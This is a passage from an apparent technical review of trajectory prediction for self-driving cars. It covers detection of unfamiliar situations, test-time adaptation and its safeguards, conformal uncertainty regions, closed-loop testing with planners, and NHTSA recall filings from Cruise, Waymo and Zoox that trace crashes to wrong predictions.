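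These delays assume a known g, the distribution of errors in unfamiliar situations, but in practice nobody knows it. The monitor can instead use the familiar distribution shifted upwards by the smallest increase worth detecting. In a separate test, this lengthened the delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps and left the false-alarm rate at about 0.035. By the paper's definition, that rate means a false alarm every 29 steps on average, far too often for a car that slows down each time. In the simulated sequences, false alarms were more than 2,000 steps apart on average, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the set-up.

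The unfamiliar cases were also artificial. Guo and Su created them with the attack method of Zhang and colleagues, which moves an agent's past positions by up to a metre. The exact time of each change is therefore known, but the experiment tests whether the monitor detects attacked tracks, which may differ from tracks recorded in snow or in a new city.

Mode-Aware CUSUM can also miss an unfamiliar situation that raises small errors only to the usual level of the high group, because each error looks normal by itself. The 2026 monitor by Guo and Su does not need to know g. It compares pairs of successive errors with the pairs seen in familiar traffic, so it can also detect a change in how often the errors switch between groups. Its delay was 15% to 35% shorter than the best earlier method's, with similar false alarms. But at a setting that caught 95% of unfamiliar cases, it also flagged 24%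 of familiar ones on NGSIM and 39% on ApolloScape. The published algorithm checks errors in blocks of 50, or once every five seconds at ten errors a second, although delays of about 17 steps suggest that the tested version checked more often.

### A warning from the history alone

The monitor in *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses only the history that the car has already observed, so it can react sooner than one that has to wait to see what happens next.

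1. Split the history into two halves. Stretch the first half to the normal input length and pass it through the trained predictor's encoder.
2. Use an additional decoder, trained for this task, to predict the second half.
3. Calculate the error of this prediction, then its gradient with respect to the values that enter the decoder's last layer.
4. Take the length of the gradient as the warning score.

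The gradient measures how strongly the error depends on these internal values. A large gradient suggests that the values would have to change considerably to fit what the agent did. The calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds and leaves the original predictor unchanged.

The table shows AUROC as a percentage, next to the best of the other methods in each test.

| Unfamiliar cases | Best other method | Gradient score |
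|---|---|---|
| New cities and weather (Shifts dataset) | 56.8% | 71.0% |
| Right turns missing from training (Argoverse 1) | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns missing from training (Argoverse 1) | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Fast driving missing from training (Argoverse 1) | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Simulated crashes at an intersection, one second ahead | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Simulated crashes at a roundabout, one second ahead | 91.1% | 95.8% |

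The other methods included ensembles, networks that reconstruct the history, and standard outlier detectors applied to the encoder's output. Using the error from step 3 instead of its gradient gave 51% on Shifts, no better than chance. A single error on half a history probably can't distinguish a hard case from an unfamiliar one, whereas CUSUM combines many errors.

On Argoverse 1, unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to poor training after they had removed so many recordings. The reported scores for this dataset were presumably calculated with a small gradient as the warning sign, but an engineer would not know in advance whether small or large gradients signal an unfamiliar situation on the road.

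The Shifts test also counts every scene from a new city as unfamiliar, even if the model predicts it well. Before relying on such a monitor, a team should check how often it flags badly wrong predictions. The crash tests come closer to this check, but they monitored a simulated planner rather than a trajectory predictor.

### Training on what just happened

The paths that road users actually take can help correct a prediction model as well as reveal its errors. Test-time training means training a model further on the data it encounters in use. *T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a version of Forecast-MAE (FMAE).

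At each step, T4P goes back to a scene from one prediction horizon earlier, whose future the car has since observed. It trains the network on the recorded positions and on a second task, masked reconstruction, in which the network fills in hidden parts of the paths and lanes. The second task keeps the deeper layers useful. When a model trained on nuScenes was tested on Lyft's dataset, training every layer on positions alone gave an error of 0.94 m, worse than the 0.86 m from training only the decoder. Adding reconstruction reduced the error from training every layer to 0.78 m.

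T4P also stores a vector for each agent. A new agent starts with the average vector for its type, and training then adjusts the vector to that agent's habits, such as hard acceleration. The table shows minADE over six modes, with a 3-second horizon for the first three tests and a 6-second horizon for the last three.

| Trained on | Driven on | No adaptation | Best earlier method | T4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
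| INTERACTION | nuScenes | 1.05 m | 0.89 m | 0.54 m |
| INTERACTION | Lyft | 1.39 m | 0.75 m | 0.39 m |
| nuScenes | Waymo | 0.43 m | 0.41 m | 0.34 m |
| nuScenes | Lyft | 1.12 m | 1.01 m | 0.78 m |
| Waymo | Lyft | 0.62 m | 0.62 m | 0.55 m |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 1.15 m | 1.08 m | 1.00 m |

The reductions range from 12% to 72% and are largest for networks trained on INTERACTION. Part of that gain may come from adjusting to a different data format, which a team could do before release.

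Much of T4P's benefit comes from its memory for each agent. Between INTERACTION and Lyft, this memory lowered the error from 0.58 to 0.39 m. It helped less in the 6-second test from nuScenes to Lyft, where scenes averaged 33 steps instead of 200, leaving less time to learn each agent's habits. If the tracker swaps two agents' identities, T4P will apply one driver's habits to the other.

On a workstation graphics card, T4P could process at least ten scenes a second while updating at every step. The best earlier method on most of the tests, which adjusts only the last layer, processed 3.3. Updating T4P only every twentieth step raised its speed to 24.2 scenes a second, but its error rose to 0.81 m, slightly worse than the earlier method's 0.75 m.

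### When a safety-critical model changes itself

A predictor that trains on surrounding vehicles while the car is driving can adapt too closely to temporary conditions. After ten minutes in a traffic jam, for example, it may still predict that cars will barely move once the road clears. Faulty tracks can also cause prediction errors, because they become training examples. Each update starts from the last one, so small errors can build up.

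*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests safeguards against harmful updates in networks that plan the ego vehicle's path directly from camera images. The method changes only about 0.01% of the parameters and keeps each one close to a moving average of its recent values. After every update, it checks whether the network would have predicted the car's latest movement better than before, and restores the previous parameters if not.

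Heavy noise in the camera images raised the UniAD network's average path error from 0.94 to 1.38 m and its collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%. Adaptation reduced these to 1.25 m and 0.72%. Adaptation without the final check still reduced the path error to 1.28 m, but the collision rate was 0.96%, slightly higher than with no adaptation. In part of the test on the SparseDrive network, adaptation without the safeguards led to a larger path error than no adaptation.

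The safeguards do not guarantee safety either. When Fang and colleagues trained UniAD only on the car's own movement, with every safeguard active, its path error fell to 1.29 m but its collision rate rose to 0.99%. An update that passes a check on path error can therefore still make the driving more dangerous. The moving average can also drift from the original parameters over a long drive. The experiments reset the network after each short scene, so they give little evidence about hours of continuous adaptation.

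Approving such a model is difficult because the tests before release apply to one fixed set of parameters, which the first update changes. A team could instead seek approval for the starting model together with its update procedure. The case for approval would be stronger if the procedure met these conditions:

- It limits how far each parameter can move from its approved value.
- It returns to the approved parameters after each drive, and whenever a separate monitor raises an alarm.
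- It records every update, so that investigators can reconstruct the exact model after a crash.
- The team has run it on traffic jams, faulty tracks and deliberately odd driving, and repeated all earlier tests on the resulting models.

The last condition matters most because a small change in the parameters can still cause a large change in a prediction. A more cautious option is to leave the model in the car unchanged, collect its failures, and release a fine-tuned version after testing. *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting*, a 2025 paper, describes training on a continuous stream of new data while rehearsing stored older examples to limit forgetting.

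A model can also adapt without changing its parameters. The pedestrian predictor in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (2025) takes examples from the current location as an additional input. Deleting the examples restores its original behaviour, although bad examples could still worsen its predictions.

### Uncertainty that matches the errors

A car can also keep its predictions as they are and adjust how much it trusts them. Conformal prediction does this by using past errors to draw a region around each predicted position. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a study of a robot moving among obstacles, gives the standard procedure. Collect n errors for one time step of the horizon, choose an accepted failure rate α, and use as the radius the error with rank

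⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 10%, the radius is the 90th smallest error. A circle of this size around a new prediction contains the true position with a probability of at least 90%, whatever predictor the car uses.

This guarantee covers one time step. The simplest way to cover all 12 steps of a path at once is to divide α by 12, which requires at least 119 recorded errors and gives larger circles. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to ensembles, whose uncertainty estimates may not be calibrated. It scales the estimated regions until they contain the true position as often as intended.

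The guarantee also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that they come from the same kind of traffic. It therefore fails in unfamiliar situations, where the car needs it most. In a nuScenes test in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), regions meant to contain the true position 90% of the time did so for only 66.9% of turning vehicles when the calibration data came from a different group. In another example, the region did contain a turning vehicle's path, but its radius grew from about 1 m after half a second to 27 m after 6 seconds, which covers a whole junction and is of little use to a planner.

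*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) calibrates each type of scenario separately, which helps if the car recognises the type. For unforeseen changes, adaptive conformal prediction updates the region as new errors arrive, as *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) explains. A simple version changes the radius q after each answer:

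q ← q + η · (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true position was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the change. With α = 10% and η = 1 m, the radius grows by 0.9 m after a miss and shrinks by 0.1 m otherwise. The radius settles where about one prediction in ten misses.

*CoCoNav* (2026) uses a more elaborate update for a robot in a crowd and limits the long-run share of misses, but this does not guarantee that the next prediction will be correct. A car that predicts 6 seconds ahead, ten times a second, makes 60 predictions before it can score the first one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) avoids this wait by enlarging the prediction regions in advance, but the designer has to assume how large the shift in conditions could be.

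Larger prediction regions can also change how other drivers behave. If the car leaves more room, they may pull into the gap, and the prediction errors measured earlier are then no longer representative. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) handles this by collecting new data with the more cautious car, recalibrating, and repeating until the regions stop changing.

### Falling back on a simple rule

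The Adaptive Prediction Ensemble (APE), by Li and colleagues, replaces a prediction from the learned model MTR with one from a constant-velocity model when MTR's prediction seems unreliable. A router network uses the scene to score both predictions and picks the one it rates better. The router trains alongside MTR, so it also learns from the poor predictions that MTR makes early in training.

APE uses a router to choose between the predictions of MTR and a constant-velocity model. When trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse, it had a minADE of 3.05 m, 7% lower than that of constant velocity, the more accurate of the two models. When trained on Argoverse and tested on Waymo, its minADE was 4.41 m, 12% lower than MTR's. On familiar data, APE was slightly less accurate than MTR because the router sometimes chose the wrong prediction. A simpler router, which switched to constant velocity when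 three copies of MTR disagreed, had errors of 4.19 m and 6.15 m in the same two tests, higher than always using the better model would have given.

APE still missed the true path in 54% of cases on Argoverse and 67% on Waymo. It chooses between two predictions, so it fails when both are bad. The gain may also be smaller in practice, because MTR's very large errors in this study probably came partly from the data format. Switching to constant velocity replaces six possible paths with one, so the planner may no longer allow for a turn. Keeping MTR's six paths and adding the constant-velocity path would be safer.

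### After the alarm

The car's response to an unfamiliar situation should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a false alarm would do. Widening the regions around predicted positions does little harm if the alarm is false, so the car can do it at a low CUSUM threshold. Slowing down needs stronger evidence, partly because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and handing over control or stopping needs the strongest evidence.

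Slowing down works because the car depends less on predictions far into the future, which have the largest errors. A car that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 3.75 seconds and 28 m to stop from 15 m/s, but 2.5 seconds and 12.5 m from 10 m/s.

Guo and colleagues propose returning control to a human driver when the alarm sounds. This works only if a driver is ready to take over, and the car has to drive safely until the driver does. A robotaxi without a driver has to slow down and find a safe place to stop.

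False alarms also become more frequent as the car monitors more agents. If each monitor has a false alarm every 37 minutes on average and the car watches 20 agents, the car will get one about every two minutes. An alarm for a single agent should therefore only make the car give that agent more room. If the errors of many agents rise together, the cause is more likely to be the road, the weather or the car's own sensors, and the car should slow down.

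## Testing the predictor together with the planner

A prediction affects safety only through what the car does with it. Open-loop tests compare predictions with a recording but don't measure how the car acts on them. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the predictions to drive a simulated car, and the tester scores how the car drives.

### Why a smaller error may not make driving safer

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with ten other cars nearby. One of them, 15 m ahead in the next lane and travelling at 14 m/s, is about to cut in. Model A predicts that this car will stay in its lane. Model B predicts the cut-in but is less accurate on the other nine cars.

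| Model | Error on each of the nine cars | Error on the car that cuts in | ADE over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 0.56 m |
| B | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.80 m |

Model A's ADE is 30% lower. With model B, however, the ego vehicle can start braking at once, and a deceleration of 6²/(2 · 15) = 1.2 m/s² is enough to match the other car's speed before they touch. With model A, the ego vehicle starts braking only when the cut-in is obvious. If that takes 2 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 3 m and the ego vehicle has to brake at 6²/(2 · 3) = 6 m/s², almost an emergency stop. Model B's larger errors on the other nine cars do no harm as long as they don't change the plan.

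Planning-aware measures are meant to capture this by giving more weight to agents that strongly affect the plan. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) derives the weights from a planning cost learned from recorded human driving. If the car that cuts in has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, model A's weighted error is (9 · 0.4 + 10 · 2.0)/19 = 1.24 m, while model B's is still 0.80 m.

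Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, found only a weak relationship between ADE and driving performance across 9,059 scenarios. Their alternative score uses a small network to estimate how likely a scene is to be critical. The higher this probability, the more the score rewards variety in the predictions over accuracy. They measure variety as √det Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predicted positions at one time step. For example, a spread of 4 m along the road and 1 m across it gives 4 m².

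This score reportedly tracks driving performance better than error measures do. But because it is an area, it can be small when the predicted futures differ only along the lane. A spread of 8 m along the road and 0.1 m across it gives an area of only 0.8 m², even though whether the car ahead brakes may determine whether there is a crash.

The ego vehicle's actions also change what others do. If it slows down because it predicts that a car will merge, the driver of that car may take the gap, even if they waited in the recording. The recorded future is then the wrong reference for judging the prediction.

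Predictions that fluctuate from moment to moment can also make a planner brake erratically. Suppose the predicted probability that a parked car will pull out alternates between 49% and 51% every tenth of a second. The displacement error of the best mode hardly changes, but a planner that considers only the most probable prediction keeps braking and releasing the brakes. Switching between no braking and a deceleration of 2 m/s² in a tenth of a second produces a jerk of 20 m/s³.

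*Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a simple check for such jumps. At each step, the tester records how the model predicts two agents will pass each other, for example which one goes first. A single switch in this prediction counts as a correction, but switching back counts as inconsistent.

### Early evidence from 2023

Tran and colleagues (2023) found no strong link between error on a fixed dataset and driving performance, and tried to explain why. They ran 50 simulated scenarios with each of eight predictors, in which other road users reacted to the ego vehicle. Of the two planners they used, RVO treated every prediction as certain and DESPOT allowed for uncertainty.

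When they calculated ADE from the predictions made during these drives, it tracked driving performance much better. They estimated that the changed interaction with other road users explained 77% of the mismatch for RVO and 70% for DESPOT. Testers cannot use the new ADE to avoid closed-loop testing, because they need the simulated drives to calculate it.

When the simulator ran in real time, DESPOT scored 0.753 with a constant-velocity model and 0.616 with HiVT, which takes 24 milliseconds per prediction. When each step allowed 30 times as much computing time, the scores rose to 0.761 and 0.753, so most of HiVT's disadvantage came from its slow predictions.

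### "Closing the Loop"

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested newer predictors with two planners. They trained MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, along with a smaller "Mini" version of each, on four datasets combined. For comparison, they used simple motion rules and an oracle given the recorded future.

The MPCC planner uses only the most probable predicted path of each agent. RBMPCC makes a separate plan for each of several possible futures, but all the plans begin the same way, so the car can wait to see what happens before committing to one.

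The drives took place in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving that the predictors had not been trained on. The simulator replayed the recorded paths of the other road users. Bouzidi and colleagues selected 50 scenes of 15 seconds in which, at some moment, the ego vehicle and another road user were on course to arrive within 3 seconds of each other at the point where their paths meet. The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, comfort and time-to-collision. A scene scores 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

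| Predictor | Parameters | minADE while driving | Score, MPCC | Score, RBMPCC | Collisions, MPCC | Collisions, RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 0.836 | 10% | 4% |
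| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 | 14% | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 million | 1.18 m | 0.580 | 0.805 | 14% | 4% |
| Motion rules | none | 1.52–2.93 m | 0.697 | 0.748 | 18% | 4% |

Wayformer had the lowest error of the learned predictors but not the highest score with either planner. MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, scored the same as MTR with the MPCC planner and higher with the RBMPCC planner. MTR had a lower minADE than MTR-Mini on data like the training set (0.60 m compared with 0.64 m), but both had 0.64 m on nuPlan recordings. The larger model's advantage may therefore have come from overfitting.

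The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of learned predictor. Even with perfect predictions, the MPCC planner caused collisions in 12% of scenes, while the RBMPCC planner caused them in 2%. RBMPCC had fewer collisions partly because it drove more slowly, averaging about 8.3 m/s compared with 9.3 m/s for MPCC.

The planners also suited different predictors. When paired with MPCC, the motion rules tied for the best score after the oracle, but they had the most collisions. They had the worst score with RBMPCC. MPCC uses only one predicted path, so it gains little from a predictor that outputs several good ones.

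Consistency over time mattered more for MPCC. Bouzidi and colleagues measured it as the distance the predicted position for the same future moment moved from one step to the next, divided by the agent's speed. AutoBot and AutoBot-Mini scored 5.46 and 6.13, compared with 2.61 to 3.18 for the other networks. Driving with these two predictors was much worse under MPCC than under RBMPCC. Dividing by speed gives slow agents a lot of weight, since a 0.5 m jump counts as 0.05 at 10 m/s but as 5 at 0.1 m/s. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance, so the importance of consistency probably depends on the planner and the predictors tested.

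Fifty scenes are too few to rank similar models. With RBMPCC, MTR had four collisions and MTR-Mini had one. Even if the two models' outcomes differed in only three scenes, one model would do better in all three a quarter of the time by chance (2 · 0.5³). The study is therefore weak evidence that MTR-Mini is safer than MTR, though it is good evidence that a much smaller model can drive about as well.

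### When lower error does go with better driving

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a closer link within one family of models. The Waymo team trained versions of one transformer with increasing amounts of computing power on 447,000 hours of driving, then briefly trained each to plan the ego vehicle's path. As the open-loop error fell, so did the number of failed simulated drives. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made far more or far less progress than the human driver had.

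They suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in design, size and training method at once. Open-loop error may therefore be a useful guide when a team enlarges one model, but a poor basis for choosing between different designs.

### Training on states that the model's own predictions led to

A model trained only on recordings learns to predict from positions that human drivers reached. In use, the car follows the start of one prediction and ends up slightly off the path a human would have taken, and the model has to predict again from there. Small errors can build up because the model never learned to correct them.

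Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, include these situations in training. Their models predict the ego vehicle's own path.

1. Predict 6 seconds ahead from a recorded position.
2. Take the mode closest to the recording and move the simulated car along it for 2 seconds.
3. Predict again from the position the car has reached, and repeat until the 6 seconds are over.
4. Compare every prediction with the recorded path, and train the model to return to it.

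This is on-policy training, in which a model learns from situations its own outputs produced. Training on the later predictions adjusts only the mode that the car followed, because the other modes did not cause the drift. Yadav and colleagues tested a version that could switch modes at each step. With replanning every half second, the final error of its most probable path was 59% higher, but with replanning every 2 seconds, it had fewer collisions (1.92% compared with 2.38%).

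They also cut the gradients between steps. The training program uses gradients to work out how to change the parameters to reduce an error. Suppose the car drifts 1 m to the left in the first 2 seconds. If gradients pass from the second prediction back through the car's movement, training can reduce the error in the second prediction by changing the first one so that the car ends up somewhere easier to predict from. With the gradients cut, the drifted position is a fixed input, so training can reduce that error only by teaching the model to steer back from it.

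The models trained without the cut collided least when they replanned at exactly the interval used in training. Models trained with the cut also worked well at shorter intervals. A team can therefore train with 2-second steps, which take less computing time, and replan more often in the car.

The table compares ordinary training with the new method when the model replans every half second.

| Dataset | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, on-policy | Off-road, ordinary | Off-road, on-policy |
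|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario (busy intersections) | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

The largest reductions, 35% in collisions and 67% in off-road driving, come from different datasets. With QCNet on Argoverse 2, the reductions were 17% and 10%. Without replanning, the two training methods gave almost the same collision rate on nuScenes (2.97% and 2.96%). On-policy training did not entirely stop errors from building up. On DeepScenario, its collision rate rose from 1.90% without replanning to 2.92% with replanning every half second.

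In these tests, the simulated car followed the predicted path without a separate planner, and the surrounding traffic moved as recorded. The study therefore does not show that the same training would improve predictions of other road users or make a car with a separate planner safer.

### The weakness of simulated road users

Road users replayed from a recording cannot react, so one may drive into the back of an ego vehicle that brakes unexpectedly. Replay can also make driving too easy. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that a model can learn to wait for a gap that the recording is certain to provide.

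They trained their model among simulated neighbours that were meant to react, and report up to 27.0% fewer collisions on nuScenes and 79.5% fewer on DeepScenario than with open-loop training. But when Yadav and colleagues tried similar neighbours in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, the neighbours mostly retraced their recorded paths and gave no clear gain over replay. The neighbours' reactions may therefore explain little of the reduction in collisions.

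Another option is to control other vehicles with a simple rule. nuPlan uses the Intelligent Driver Model, which adjusts each vehicle's speed based on the vehicle ahead. Vehicles that follow this rule will not swerve to avoid the ego vehicle. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all, because their behaviour is hard to model.

Learned behaviour can make simulated vehicles more realistic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used learned behaviour for the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, and this gave times-to-collision closer to those in recorded traffic than rule-based behaviour did. With the same planner, the ego vehicle's collision rate was 1.45% among the learned vehicles and 2.33% among the rule-based ones, so the choice of simulated drivers can change a test result. Peng and colleagues also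 report that their traffic shows more clearly the advantages of learned planners in complex scenes.

Simulated road users with learned behaviour are controlled by a prediction model. If that model and the predictor being tested were trained on similar recordings, both may lack the same rare behaviour. The simulated drivers would then be easier to predict than real ones, and the test would miss the most important failures.

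### A closed-loop test plan

The plan below compares a new predictor with the one it would replace. Both should run with the planner and software intended for the car, and the tests should include any delay from the car's computer.

1. **Scenes.** Use a random sample of ordinary drives to find needless braking, and a separate set of interactive scenes to find missed dangers. Bouzidi and colleagues' 3-second rule is a practical way to select the second set. Add the slices on which the predictor did badly in open-loop tests, and scenes from a city missing from its training data.
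2. **Road users.** Run every scene with replayed traffic and again with reactive traffic. If the two disagree about which predictor is better, examine the scenes responsible before choosing one.
3. **Perturbations.** Repeat the drives with drifting position errors, late detections, missing agents, identity switches and a shifted map. Give the same faulty data to the planner, which also uses agents' current positions, but keep the true positions in the simulator so that a missed cyclist can still be hit. Add attacks only as a separate worst-case test.
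4. **Runs.** Drive each scene with both predictors and, if anything in the system is random, with at least five random seeds.
5. **Outcomes.** Report collisions caused by the ego vehicle, off-road driving, the shortest time-to-collision, hard braking with no conflict ahead, jerk, progress and late predictions. Set a limit for each in advance, because a combined score can hide a rise in collisions behind smoother driving.
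6. **Diagnosis.** Repeat every failed drive in replayed traffic with oracle predictions. If the failure disappears, the predictor contributed to it. If it remains, the planner or the replayed traffic is probably at fault. This does not work with reactive traffic, where the future depends on what the ego vehicle does.

The number of scenes depends on the difference that the test has to detect. Suppose the old predictor leads to collisions in 4% of interactive scenes, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2% at the 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

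n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.04 · 0.96 + 0.02 · 0.98) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

independent scenes for each predictor. Using the same scenes for both usually reduces this number. Extra seeds show how much the results vary by chance, but they do not replace extra scenes.

At 15 seconds each, 1,140 scenes take 4.75 hours in real time. Testing two predictors with two kinds of traffic and five seeds takes 95 hours before any perturbations are added, so a team will need to run simulations in parallel. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a two-stage test that needs less computation and whose scores correlated strongly with nuPlan's closed-loop scores. A team could use it to screen out weak candidates before the full test.

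### Systems without a separate predictor

End-to-end driving systems turn sensor data into a planned path without a separate prediction module. Most of the test plan still applies, because the scenes, road users and outcomes do not depend on how the system works internally. However, the tester cannot replace the predictions with an oracle's and has to apply perception faults to the sensor data instead of the tracks. This requires realistic images of situations that nobody recorded. *CriticalScenes* (2026) creates them by adding collision courses to photorealistic reconstructions of ordinary drives.

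Displacement error is a poor guide to driving performance for these systems too. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven systems, but the figures in their table give only −0.14. If lower error reliably meant better driving, the correlation would be close to −1.

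An open-loop score that counts collisions, road departures and progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. They also note that the same system's Bench2Drive score varies by about five points between runs. Some current tests still run each scene only once, including the 913-scene test in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026).

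A system without a prediction module may still predict internally. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for such predictions in three networks that receive lists of vehicles instead of camera images. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read another vehicle's future position from a network's internal values. In the two networks they examined in the moments before collisions, the signal for the area around the ego vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. This does not show that the networks usually detect danger late, because early detection may have prevented other collisions.

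Jeon and colleagues then changed the internal prediction, and the plan changed in 113 of 181 cases, so the networks do use these predictions. Only 34 of the cases tested whether correcting a wrong prediction improved the plan, too few to estimate how often better predictions would prevent a crash. In a separate test, the researchers removed all the other vehicles from the scene. The networks left the road more often, even though driving should have become easier, which suggests that they had partly relied on surrounding traffic to determine where to drive.

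## Crashes traced to wrong predictions

Simulations can show how a wrong prediction might cause a crash, but much of the public evidence that this happens on real roads comes from recall filings. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles in the US must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company installs on its own fleet.

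In three filings, the company itself named a wrong prediction of another vehicle's movement as a reason for a crash.

| Company | Crash | Vehicles with the software | Affected software dates from | Time from crash to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | San Francisco, 23 March 2023 | 300 | January 2023 | 2 days |
| Waymo | Phoenix, 11 December 2023 (two crashes) | 444 | March 2022 | 9 days for the first cars, 32 for the last |
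| Zoox | Las Vegas, 8 April 2025 | 270 | August 2024 | 9 days |

The filings do not cover how the companies built, trained or tested their predictors. Any claim here about which test would have exposed a fault before release is therefore an inference from the crash descriptions, not a finding by the companies or NHTSA.

### Cruise and the bending bus

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a city bus with a flexible joint in the middle pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car at first detected both sections of the bus, but as the bus moved into its lane, the rear section hid the front one, and the bus then slowed down. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 10 mph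 (16 km/h), according to Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. The collision damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody.

The vehicle wrongly relied on a guess about the front section of the bus when its sensors could still detect the rear section slowing down. The assumption that the rear of a bus follows the front is sound.

A perturbation test would probably have exposed this fault. The test would take recordings of articulated buses slowing down, delete the front section from the last few seconds of the input, and compare the prediction with the rear section's actual path. If a bus brakes at 2 m/s² and the model predicts constant speed, the error is 4 m after 2 seconds and 9 m after 3. Deleting the whole bus would not reproduce the fault, which arises only when the car stops detecting one section but still detects the other.

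Testing on a slice of bending buses might not have revealed the problem unless the slice included enough buses that braked just after their front section disappeared from view. Cruise's cars encountered bending buses every day without a similar crash. Closed-loop tests could also have missed the problem, because when Cruise later simulated very similar encounters, collisions were extremely unlikely. They required a particular combination of positions, speed and braking time. The perturbation test only has to produce a wrong prediction to reveal the problem, and wrong predictions are probably more common than crashes.

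### Waymo and the towed pickup

In Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a central turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that both collisions happened at low relative speeds and caused no injuries. Neither car had passengers, and the damage was minor, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

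Waymo attributes the wrong prediction to the persistent mismatch between the orientations of the two trucks, but does not say where the software expected the pickup to go. The software may have relied too much on the pickup's heading. Vehicles nearly always move forwards or backwards along the line of their body, so a network can learn this pattern from almost any recording, but the pickup was moving at an angle to that line.

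A good first test would be to score the model only on vehicles that travel for more than two seconds at an angle of at least 20° to their own bodies, which a program could select. Waymo considers such encounters exceptionally rare, so there may be too few recordings for a reliable score. In that case, the tester could rotate the headings of ordinary towed vehicles by various angles and leave their positions unchanged. The recorded future path would still be a reasonable reference, because the tow truck determines where the towed vehicle goes.

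Wrong headings also caused very large errors in Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues' tests. Those headings represented a measurement fault, but the pickup really was at an angle, so training a network to correct such headings could make it worse at handling a vehicle like this one.

The second collision is weak evidence of how common the fault was, because both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup. But it shows that cars in a fleet can make the same mistake within minutes of each other.

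### Zoox and the hesitating car

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox reported a software fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). When a Zoox vehicle was travelling at more than 40 mph (64 km/h) and another car edged out of a driveway, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the Zoox vehicle's lane. The Zoox vehicle could then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time if the car stopped instead.

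In Las Vegas, an empty robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that a passenger car would keep going. The car stopped instead. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit it, causing minor damage to both vehicles and no injuries, according to a company statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International.

The statement describes the car as "quickly approaching" the lane, but the filing describes it as moving forward little by little. A fast approach gives more reason than a slow one to expect a car to pull out, so a test should include both.

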